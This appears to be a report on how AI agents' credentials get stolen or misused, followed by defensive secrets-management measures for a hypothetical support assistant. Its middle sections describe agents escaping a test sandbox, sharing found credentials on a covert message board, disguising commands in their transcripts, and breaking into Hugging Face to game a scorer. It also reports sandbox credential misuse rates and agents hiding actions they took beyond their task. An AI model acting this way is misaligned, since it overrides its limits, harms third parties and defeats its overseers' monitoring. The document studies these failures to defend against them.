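The model's alignment does little to prevent the bills that thieves run up with stolen keys. If a thief uses a stolen key to translate documents or write ordinary code, the requests look like anyone else's, and a well-aligned model has no reason to refuse them. The model's safeguards matter more when the thief wants help with a crime.

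Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February through August 2026. On a restricted criminal forum, Bitsight found a seller offering an AI agent that searches other people's systems for weaknesses. The buyer supplies stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, and the owners of those keys pay for the scans. The seller claims 1,072 findings across 199 scanned machines, which Bitsight could not verify.

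In this arrangement, the seller has no model of its own, so requests still go to the provider's model, which can refuse them. Pogorelec's claim that the arrangement sidesteps the provider's safety training therefore seems too strong. Bitsight also found skilled forum members moving toward models that anyone can download and run on a rented server. No provider monitors that use, and some users remove the model's safety behavior altogether. Stolen keys are less useful to people running their own models, but better safeguards on the major companies' models won't stop them either.

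Gateways such as LiteLLM are attractive targets because they hold keys for many models in one place. In August, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a LiteLLM gateway in which the intruder collected API keys for model providers and the gateway's master key. Amazon has caught attackers using ARTEX, an open-source AI security-testing tool, to look for API keys in LiteLLM and in Dify, a platform for building AI applications. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* explains that Amazon recorded them on decoy servers, so the finding shows what the attackers wanted but not whether they succeeded against real targets.

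*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes another experiment with decoys, this time fake AWS credentials that raise an alarm when anyone tries them. Over six days, one operator took 53 of them and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. The operator's program posed as the web crawlers that AI companies use to collect pages. The security company GreyNoise has seen the same disguise, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials*. The test covers only one operator and decoy keys, but if thieves use real keys as quickly, a company can't count on a person noticing a leak before a thief uses the key.

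Thieves can also use AI agents to steal credentials in bulk. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a thief, apparently after money, who used a system of several agents to steal thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

A larger campaign ran from November 9 to 19. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* reports that an attacker used AI and a known flaw in widely used web software to take more than 50,000 credentials, including keys for AI services, cloud accounts, databases and payment systems. CloudSEK's headline figure of over 19,000 victims seems to count servers, which belonged to just over 400 organizations. CloudSEK also says the attacker used stolen resources for further attacks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, adds that the victims paid for most of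 the campaign.

CloudSEK found this campaign by getting into the attackers' infrastructure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations* that CloudSEK recovered a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data. Faisal also reports that the attackers checked public records for newly launched websites every three minutes, which is close to what METR suspects happened to its researcher's dashboard. Arghire (2026) says in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* that the attackers tested the credentials and stockpiled the valuable ones, and much of the harm may therefore still be to come.

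In these campaigns, the most important model may be the one the thieves use to steal. If it refused to help, they would have to work more slowly or find another model. Its developer therefore has a reason to prevent misuse, but a company whose keys are at risk has no control over that model.

News reports can be unclear about whose agent is involved. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* covers attackers who used AntiFox, an AI security-testing tool, to search for credentials and break into AWS accounts. TechRadar's summary describes attackers abusing the tool for their own purposes and doesn't mention anyone taking over an agent that a victim was running. The theft of AWS credentials was real, but it is not an example of credential hijacking of an agent as this report uses the term.

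Wiz has tried to connect some of these events. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) link nine incidents that AI developer platforms disclosed in October to a trend of attacks run by AI agents. They describe "explosive growth" in successful attacks of this kind in the three weeks before their November 23 post. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, and any increase may be partly due to companies looking harder for them.

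### What the public record leaves out

The public record contains only thefts that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, and nobody knows how many others there were. METR published its account about five months after the theft. Google thought the Drift theft might have affected 700 organizations, and a month later most of them had said nothing publicly. A company can cite these cases as evidence that such thefts happen, but it cannot use them to calculate a yearly probability for its own support assistant without knowing how many agents' credentials could have been stolen.

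The record probably also overrepresents conspicuous thefts. People notice a huge bill or a tampered release that thousands download, but a thief who used a stolen token to read a few customer records each day could easily go unnoticed. Sometimes nobody could have known whether a theft had occurred, as with the agent keys that Moltbook exposed.

Many of the cases involve stolen computing power. There is much less evidence of thieves taking over someone else's agent and giving it work. The attacker in the METR case is known to have given an agent one order, which was to reveal its key. In the LiteLLM case, the attacker had the master key to a tool that runs agents, but no published report describes the attacker giving an agent orders. In the Drift and Vercel cases, the attackers used tokens to reach data and other accounts, and no published report describes the agents playing a part.

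Thieves may leave agents alone because a token or key is easier to use directly, in which case future thefts will look much the same. Or few agents so far may have had enough authority to be worth taking over. If so, the public cases to date would understate the danger once companies let agents issue refunds or manage other systems.

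## When agents themselves misuse or expose credentials

An agent can also steal credentials without an outsider directing it. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. That attack involved both credential theft and misalignment.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and prove it by retrieving a piece of hidden data, called the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent and never intended to release it. It ran both models without the safeguards that normally block help with attacks, because it wanted to measure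 their full ability.

OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but the agents found weaknesses in the surrounding software and got out. They then searched online for material about their test.

Some of the credentials the agents used were their own. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for an internal service that supplies software packages. In May, agents began using that login to leave each other notes, and OpenAI says this did not require exploiting any flaw. A check on the credential could not have stopped this, because the login was valid and OpenAI had given it to the agents using it.

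On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could add material to the site, then posted the credentials on a message board that the agents had set up among themselves.

| Credential | Where the agents got it | What it gave them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | A public dataset | Permission to add material to the site as those users |
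| Credentials for Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face's own servers, from July 11 | Private data and control of more systems |
| Credentials for its private network, cloud accounts, code and staff messaging | Systems the agents had already broken into | Private source code and other internal data |
| A user's credential for another company's storage service | Already public by July 9 | Somewhere to keep stolen credentials and data |

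The users' credentials were not enough by themselves, and the agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software. They eventually ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between July 9 and 13. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary, which says that the only customer content the agents read was five datasets apparently related to the tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

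Hugging Face could not tell at first that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, correctly says that an autonomous AI system carried out the intrusion, but asks whether "the attacker" had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20. In the meantime, Hugging Face had treated it like any other theft. It had closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials and advised users to replace theirs, which was the right response whether the intruder was a criminal or somebody's misaligned agents.

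### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. These records show that within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. The agents held back because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. After that, much of their work went into fooling the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

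About 700 agents attacked another company to get around the check, but as far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented it, and the scorer would have accepted the flags.

METR's account of the motive is probably better, because METR could read the agents' reasoning while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from their actions. But METR had far too much material for three people to analyze, so it relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". It also found that the agents under investigation had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Still, both METR and Hugging Face say that the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

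METR's report includes reasoning in which agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. At least for those agents, a misunderstanding about what the task allowed does not explain their behavior. Earlier coverage made the behavior sound more innocent. In July, Fortune (2026) described the models as simply completing a task and suggested that they might not have considered it cheating.

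OpenAI traces the behavior to its tests and its training. A persistent model given an impossible task has few options besides cheating. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group.

Training had also rewarded models for overstepping their limits. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behavior became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Agents had also used other people's credentials before. In May, they used tokens they had found online belonging to at least seven Hugging Face users, in one case to search for a missing file.

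The support assistant that falsely closes tickets has a smaller version of this problem.

### What better protection of the keys would have changed

The 14 credentials in the public dataset would have worked just as well for a criminal as they did for OpenAI's agents. Finding and revoking exposed keys is useful against both threats, so evidence that a company does this can support both parts of its safety case. But that evidence cannot replace evidence about the model, because the agents would have had the same aims even if every key had been secured.

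Events at OpenAI earlier that month support this. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that someone had taken over its package service, and the intruders turned out to be its own agents. It took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of the next day, it had also removed the shared login from new work and blocked the known weaknesses. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI was still running the same research model, and by July 8 agents had found another way to reach the internet.

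A perfectly aligned model would not have carried out this attack. It is harder to say whether the attack would have happened if no credential could be stolen, because the agents also relied on software flaws. They might have failed to get into Hugging Face and kept trying to cheat inside OpenAI's own systems.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That seems right, although good controls could still make such incidents rarer and less harmful.

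The surrounding software can also change how a model behaves. OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, that tendency could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when the model ran with the standard program and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI designed the test after the attack and ran it on its own product, so the result may not hold for other kinds of misbehavior. A company could still cite a result like this as evidence against misalignment, but only for an agent that runs with the same program and instructions.

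### Agents that were told they were in a simulation

The models' aims may have mattered less in the four incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In these incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

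A perfectly aligned model might have done the same thing if it believed what it had been told, though a more careful one might have noticed that the systems were real and stopped. The most obvious fix is to the surrounding software. Whoever runs such a test should check that the simulation is isolated from real systems before telling the model so.

These incidents also show how much the number of known incidents depends on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

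### How often models use credentials they shouldn't

Anthropic has measured how often its models use credentials they should leave alone. It put them in a sandbox, a closed test environment, with gaps deliberately left in it, and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results from November. Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

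The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to mean much, but the drop from 39% is large. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two models are the same underlying model. The result for Mythos, which is restricted to approved organizations, is therefore also relevant to Fable, which anyone can use.

Mythos 5.2 probably misuses credentials in fewer than 3.1% of ordinary jobs. The testers weakened the sandbox on purpose, and most jobs don't put a forbidden credential within the agent's reach. The figure also includes files, so the rate for credentials alone could be lower. But the test could understate the rate if Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. It voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

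Figures from real use look very different. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, the version between these two, reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion is a single output from the model, while a scenario may involve hundreds of them. If the chance of misconduct were 0.01% per completion and each completion were independent, the chance of at least one instance in a job of 300 completions would be:

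1 − (1 − 0.0001)^300 ≈ 3%

The two figures cover different behavior in different models, so the similarity to 3.1% is a coincidence. The calculation only shows that a tiny rate per completion can add up to a noticeable rate per job. Monitoring also counts only the misconduct it detects.

To turn the sandbox result into an estimate for an agent in use, a company would also need to know how often the agent comes across a credential that it shouldn't use:

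expected misuses per year = (times per year such a credential is within reach) × (share of those times the agent uses it)

Suppose the support assistant handles 100,000 tickets a year, and in one of every 10,000 it can reach a working password that a customer or employee has pasted in. That gives it ten opportunities a year to misuse a password. If the sandbox rates applied, a model like Mythos 5.2 would do so about once every three years, and a model like Mythos 5 about four times a year.

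The share in this formula depends mainly on the model, while the number of opportunities depends mainly on the surrounding software. If the company removed passwords from 90% of those tickets before the model read them, the expected number would fall by 90% with either model. A thief who copied the tickets would also find fewer passwords.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a broader catalogue of 44 incidents in which agents took steps that were clearly against their users' intentions. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of misalignment risks from agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study.

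| Where the incidents came from | Number |
| --- | --- |
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's published system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the study, anonymously | 2 |

METR's catalogue excludes tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and METR believes that most of the incidents from public sources happened during real use. The catalogue is a useful supplement to sandbox results because it shows that agents act against their users' wishes even when nobody is trying to provoke them.

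METR's catalogue of incidents doesn't show how often agents misuse or expose credentials. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Nearly half of the catalogue comes from Anthropic's system cards, but that may only mean Anthropic publishes more detail than other companies. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

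Not all of the 44 incidents involve credentials. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* mentions agents that escaped sandboxes, gained permissions they should not have had, invented results and tried to hide what they had done. A safety case should therefore not cite "44 incidents" as a count of credential misuse.

In 25 of the incidents, the agent exceeded its task and took some step to hide what it had done. None of these agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 25. The Hugging Face attack makes that less reassuring, because some of OpenAI's agents disguised commands in their own transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

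After the attack, METR called on AI companies to investigate the worst incidents in depth, preferably with independent researchers in charge. It wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and search the training data for earlier examples. An investigation of a stolen key needs very little of this, and replacing the key ends the thief's access through it. When an agent has misused a key, investigators also have to find out why, because the same model may misuse another key.

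### Careless exposure

Agents can also leak credentials for no apparent purpose. In a hypothetical example, a user asks a coding assistant to write setup instructions for a program. The assistant copies a working database password from a settings file into the instructions, and the user publishes them. The leak does not help with the task, and it causes no harm until somebody finds and uses the password.

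Under the broad definition used here, this still counts as misalignment, as does Okta's agent entering its passwords in an inquiry form. But the agent at OpenAI did something very different with the 14 credentials. It checked that they worked before giving them to other agents, which is hard to explain as an accident.

Testers could try to tell carelessness from goal-driven misuse by putting a fake password within an agent's reach in two versions of a task. Using or passing on the password would help the agent finish one version and make no difference in the other. An agent that leaks the password equally often in both is probably careless. If it leaks the password mainly when doing so helps, the cause is more likely to be the way it pursues its goal.

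A careless agent is easier to protect against than one that uses credentials to reach a goal. The surrounding software can keep passwords out of the model's input, or search its output for anything that looks like a password before the text leaves the company. These measures also help against the second kind of agent, but it may look for another route when one is blocked, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

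Some leaks are hard to classify. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material for making administrator credentials in a part of the package service that anyone inside could read without logging in. Agents involved in the earlier attacks had left it there, perhaps to use later or perhaps because they hadn't cleaned up after themselves. The agents that found it used it to regain administrator access to the service. OpenAI had already replaced credentials and closed flaws once that month, and it had to do so again.

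## Limiting what a stolen credential can do

A company can't guarantee that nobody will copy its agent's credentials, but it can limit in advance what a copy could be used to do. Security engineers already do this for ordinary software and call it secrets management. NIST's *Back to the Future*, from August 2026, argues that most of the weaknesses in how agents log in are decades old. Agents make them worse because they work faster than people and may try routes nobody planned for.

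A company has to know which permissions it has granted before it can narrow them, and it can replace keys more easily once programs no longer share them.

### Finding credentials and removing spare ones

The broadband company would begin by listing every credential its support assistant can reach. The obvious ones are the API key for the model, the tokens for the ticketing system and the database, and the operator's login. For each one, the company should record what it gives access to, who issued it, where every copy is, when it expires and who can revoke it.

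Credentials that nobody meant to give the assistant are harder to find. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, documents and logs. An assistant that runs under an employee's account on her laptop can usually read whatever she can. The list should also cover passwords that customers have pasted into tickets.

Such a list can miss whole systems. Vercel's purchasing records would not have included Context.ai, and METR's stolen key was on a researcher's personal server. The company can find more by also checking authorization servers' and model providers' records of the credentials they have issued, and by searching its code for strings that look like keys.

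GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, published the newest large count from searches of this kind. It found about 28.65 million secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) in code that programmers published on GitHub in 2025, up 34% from 2024, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services, up 81%.

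The overall rise in leaked secrets mostly reflects a larger amount of code. Public commits (saved sets of changes) rose 42.7% to 1.94 billion, while leaked secrets per thousand commits fell slightly, from about 16 to 15. Leaks of AI credentials grew much faster than the code. These figures show how easily keys become public, but not how often thieves use them.

Once the list exists, the company can remove the credentials the assistant doesn't need. It has to revoke each one with its issuer, because the LiteLLM case shows that deleting a copy isn't enough. The Hacker News (2026) describes slow cleanup as the industry's lasting weakness.

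Revoking a key can also break a forgotten job that runs once a quarter. If the issuer allows it, the company can disable the key for a few months before revoking it, so that a mistake is easy to undo.

### Giving each agent its own identity

According to NIST, agents commonly work under a person's login, but they should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system operating them. Otherwise the company can't cut off the agent without also cutting off the employee. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows a planted instruction to export a customer list at 2 a.m., and the logs record this as a normal export by the employee.

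Agents can also share a login with one another, as OpenAI's did for the package service. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, covers both problems in the third item of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, "Identity and Privilege Abuse". Zealynx's *OWASP ASI03 Explained* says this item includes agents that share an identity across users, tools that inherit too many permissions from the machine they run on, and systems that treat a local connection as proof of who is calling.

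The company must also decide whether to issue one identity to the assistant as a whole, one to each running copy, or one to each task. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may run for only minutes and act for several people within a single task, which favors narrower identities. But the company must issue, record and cancel each extra identity. NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asks whether an agent's identity details should last for one task or stay fixed.

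A reasonable compromise would be to give the support assistant one lasting identity and a separate token for each ticket. An investigator could then tell which agent acted and on which ticket, and the company wouldn't have to manage 100,000 identities a year.

### Proving identity without a stored password

An agent with its own identity still needs a way to prove it. A thief can copy a password stored in a file. Workload identity avoids this risk by recognizing a program from where and how it runs. The standards NIST recommends for this include SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone).

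With SPIRE, the standard's reference software, the support assistant would get its identity as follows:

1. A helper program on the assistant's server proves to a central identity server which machine it is on, for example with a statement signed by the cloud provider.
2. The assistant asks the helper for an identity, without sending any password.
3. The helper asks the operating system about the program that is calling, such as which account it runs under and which file it started from.
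4. If the answers match a rule that the company registered earlier, the assistant receives a signed identity document. This is either a certificate with a matching private key or a token, and it typically expires within an hour or so.
5. The assistant presents the document to other systems, and the helper supplies a new one before it expires.

The company no longer has to store a permanent login secret for the assistant on the server. But the helper identifies only the program and can't tell who controls it, so a thief who gets code running under the assistant's account may pass as the assistant and receive valid documents for as long as the access lasts. A loose rule, such as one that accepts any program on the server, makes this easier.

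Workload identity also does not protect against a misaligned model. The assistant that falsely closes tickets is the right program running on the right machine, so it gets its identity document every time.

### Narrowing each permission

The company can narrow a permission by limiting which system a token works on, which actions it allows, which records it covers, and how many changes the assistant can make in an hour. The support assistant needs to read customer records and update contact details, but it doesn't need to delete records or export the whole table.

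Limiting what a credential can do is one of the few steps that work against both thieves and misaligned agents. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. The test environment already let them do more than the testers had authorized, so they did not have to escape from it. A better-aligned model might have held back, but narrower internet access would have blocked many of these actions whatever the model's aims.

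This approach has some expert support. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists what would most improve AI security, and permission frameworks for agents came third in importance. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, includes rules on permissions. The July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes authorization optional, so the fact that an agent uses MCP says nothing about whether its connections are protected. For connections over the web that do use authorization, the rules include these:

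- The agent's software must name the tool server that it wants a token for.
- The tool server must reject any token issued for a different server.
- The agent's software should request only the scopes that its task needs.

A companion page, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), forbids a tool server from passing the agent's token to another service. If everyone follows these rules, someone who steals a token for the ticketing server can't use it on the database.

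The scope rules don't guarantee that a token carries only the permissions an agent needs. If a tool server doesn't say which scopes a request needs, the agent's software asks for every scope on the server's published list. The list is meant to be minimal, but the rule doesn't enforce this. When an agent needs more permissions partway through a job, its software requests the new scopes together with all the scopes it requested before. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that this helps with long tasks. It also means that a token can accumulate permissions over the day, so a thief who steals it later gets more of them. The broadband company could avoid this by starting every ticket with a new, narrow token.

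Permissions can also be too narrow. NIST warns that if an agent constantly asks a person for approval, the person will start clicking "allow" without reading. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* recommends least privilege for tools and a separate authorization for every high-impact action. For example, the support assistant could be allowed to change one address on its own but need a person's approval to change a hundred.

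### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

To issue a token for each ticket, the company needs a way to turn broad authority into narrow authority. Token exchange, defined in the 2020 internet standard RFC 8693, is one way to do this.

When a ticket arrives, the assistant's software sends the authorization server proof of its own identity and a token that represents the employee in charge of the database. It asks for a new token for one system and one purpose. If company policy allows this, the server issues a token that names both the employee and the assistant, like the one in the IETF draft. The standard also allows a token that names only the employee.

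Token exchange has some limits that a safety case should take into account:

- The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower. That depends on the authorization server's policy.
- Ordinary scopes are often too coarse to express "this customer's record only". NIST points to a newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, for such details.
- The exchange normally leaves the original token valid. A thief who finds the employee's broad token has no need for the narrow one, so the company should keep the broad token away from the assistant's server.
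- If the assistant passes work to a second agent, the new token can list both. The standard treats earlier agents in the list as information only, so the database must not base its decision on them.

According to Darinor, this last gap is that nobody yet enforces the delegation chain. If the second agent should have less authority than the first, the company has to set that limit in the policy for issuing the second token.

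### Keeping keys away from the model

The IETF draft's rule that a model should never see a credential requires something else to hold it. *Artificial intelligence agents need access, not secrets* (Berzinski, 2026) sums up the idea in its title. A separate service, often called a broker, receives the assistant's request without a credential and checks whether the company's policy allows it. If so, the broker attaches the credential, forwards the request and returns the result without the credential.

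The company has to decide how strictly to separate the assistant from the broker. If they run in the same program, the model doesn't see the key, but a thief who gets into the program can read it. Running the broker under a different account or on a different machine is safer. Project Navi, in a comment on NIST's concept paper, proposes three isolated compartments for agents that write software: one for the untrusted agent, one for the broker, and one for carrying out privileged actions.

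A broker prevents a model from giving a key to someone who asks for it, as in the METR case, or pasting it into a form, as in Okta's test. A thief in the operator's session can still give the assistant orders, but only until the session ends, because there is no key to take away.

A broker that holds every key is also an attractive target, as the attacks on LiteLLM gateways show. If it checks only that a request came from the assistant, and not whether the request fits the ticket, it can become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

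Credentials can also reach an agent or its tools without passing through the broker. MCP's authorization rules for the web don't apply to tool programs that run on the user's machine and communicate directly with the agent's software. Those programs take their credentials from the environment instead, which can include settings like those the attacker read at Vercel. And an agent can ask its user for a password during a task, which puts the password directly into the model's input. NIST notes MCP's warning against requesting passwords through its feature for asking users questions.

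### Shortening lifetimes

A thief has less time to use a stolen token if it expires quickly. In September 2026, NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued final, voluntary guidance on protecting tokens. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports that the guidance limits access tokens to one hour and requires services to reject expired ones. Under MCP's rules, authorization servers should issue "short-lived" access tokens, but the rules don't specify how long that is.

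Shortening a credential's lifetime limits the loss from theft but doesn't prevent it, because a thief can still do harm within an hour. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* cites a finding by the security group Unit 42 that criminals feed stolen AI keys into resale services within minutes.

METR's figures give a rough idea of how much it would help:

$600,000 ÷ 21 days ≈ $28,600 a day ≈ $1,200 an hour

If the thief had spent at this steady rate, a daily cap of $2,000 would have limited the loss to $42,000 over the same 21 days. Revoking the key after one day would have limited it to $28,600. A key that expired after an hour, and that the thief couldn't renew, would have limited it to about $1,200.

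Other thieves have spent faster, as the two-day bill at the startup in Mexico and the $100,000-a-day cases in Google's research show. The comparison changes at those rates:

| Control | At METR's average rate | At the startup's rate | At $100,000 a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, for 21 days | $600,000 | $864,000 | $2,100,000 |
| $2,000 daily cap, for 21 days | $42,000 | $42,000 | $42,000 |
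| Revocation after one day | $28,600 | $41,200 | $100,000 |
| One-hour key, no renewal | $1,200 | $1,700 | $4,200 |

The cap is the only control here whose result doesn't depend on how fast the thief spends. With both a cap and revocation after a day, the loss would be $2,000 at any of these rates. But METR had no way to set a limit on its key, and a cap that low might have interrupted its own evaluations. A thief who uses up the day's allowance also stops the agent from working.

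The $1,200 figure applies only if the thief copies the key and leaves. METR's attacker had added a login key to the researcher's server and might have been able to return for each new key until METR shut the server down. In that case, a one-hour key would have saved very little.

A thief who steals a refresh token can get around the one-hour limit by renewing access every hour, without returning to steal another token. After 504 hours, or 21 days, the loss is back to $600,000. This is why Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke Drift's refresh tokens as well as its access tokens.

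A stolen refresh token is harder to abuse if the assistant must prove its identity at each renewal. For programs that can't keep a secret, the Model Context Protocol requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token at every use. The old token stops working, so if the thief and the assistant both try to use it, the second attempt fails and reveals that two copies exist. The server can then cancel both. But if the assistant is no longer running, nobody makes the second attempt, and the thief can keep renewing access.

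Short token lifetimes help less when the thief wants data, because copying a customer table may take only minutes. Limiting the number of records an account can open is more useful. The support assistant handles 100,000 tickets a year, or about 11 an hour on average. If the database let the assistant's account open at most 50 records an hour, the assistant would usually stay under the limit, and a thief with a one-hour token could read about 50 customers' records instead of all of them.

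### Tying a token to a private key

A sender-constrained token, unlike a bearer token, works only if the caller also proves possession of a private key. NIST says that one method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), can prevent many kinds of token theft from succeeding. The internet standard RFC 9449 defines it, and for the support assistant it would work like this:

1. The assistant's software creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
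2. When it requests an access token, it signs a short statement with the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For every request to the database, the software signs a new statement that includes the type of request, the address it is going to, the time and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The database checks that the signature matches the key named in the token and that the statement is recent and fits the request.

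A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign the statement without the private key, so the database rejects the request. The protection depends on where that key is stored. If Drift had kept private keys in the same cloud environment as its customers' tokens, tying the tokens to those keys might have made no difference.

A thief on the assistant's own machine can do more. If the private key is in an ordinary file, the thief can copy it along with the token and use both elsewhere. If the key is in a security chip that never releases it, the thief can't copy it but may be able to make the chip sign requests for as long as the access lasts. The thief could also collect signed statements to use later, but the database can prevent this by requiring each statement to contain a fresh value it chose. A thief who controls the assistant doesn't need access to the key, because the assistant's software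 will sign any request the assistant sends.

DPoP therefore mostly prevents a thief from using a stolen credential without continued access to the machine. This is a real improvement, since removing the thief from the machine then ends the theft. But a company can't assume its agents have this protection, because under Model Context Protocol's July rules, an agent's software is supposed to send access tokens as bearer tokens.

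Tying a token to a key does little to stop a misaligned agent from misusing its own token, because the agent's software legitimately holds the private key and will sign a false change to a customer's record just as it would a correct one. The key requirement would help if the agent found someone else's token, as OpenAI's agents did, because that token would not work without its owner's key.

### Replacing keys on a schedule

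Some credentials can't expire every hour. The company has to rotate these, which means issuing a new credential, moving every program over to it and revoking the old one. Rotation fails if the company doesn't revoke the old credential, or if the thief can still read the place where the company stores the new one.

The signing key needs the most protection. The authorization server uses it to mark tokens as genuine, so a thief who has it may be able to forge a token for any agent, with any scope and lifetime. The joint guidance followed two attacks of this general kind. In one, Mascellino reports, foreign attackers used a signing key that had been exposed by mistake to forge tokens and take more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The guidance calls for replacing signing keys at least every 90 days in high-impact systems and at least once a year in others. It also says systems of moderate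 impact and above should keep these keys in hardware-backed or isolated storage, and that nobody should write tokens to logs.

The public cases suggest that rotating ordinary API keys every 90 days gives little protection against a thief who acts quickly. If a 21-day theft like METR's started at a random point in the schedule, the next rotation would have about a 23% chance (21 ÷ 90) of interrupting it. But LiteLLM's master key leaked in May and the attacker used it in October, more than 90 days later, so the same schedule would have disabled it in time. Scheduled rotation works best against leaks that nobody noticed or followed up. It also gives the company practice at replacing keys without breaking anything, which is useful in an emergency.

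METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems. It has also shortened the life of its credentials and reduced various permissions, but it doesn't say by how much, so a reader can't tell how much harm a similar theft would do today.

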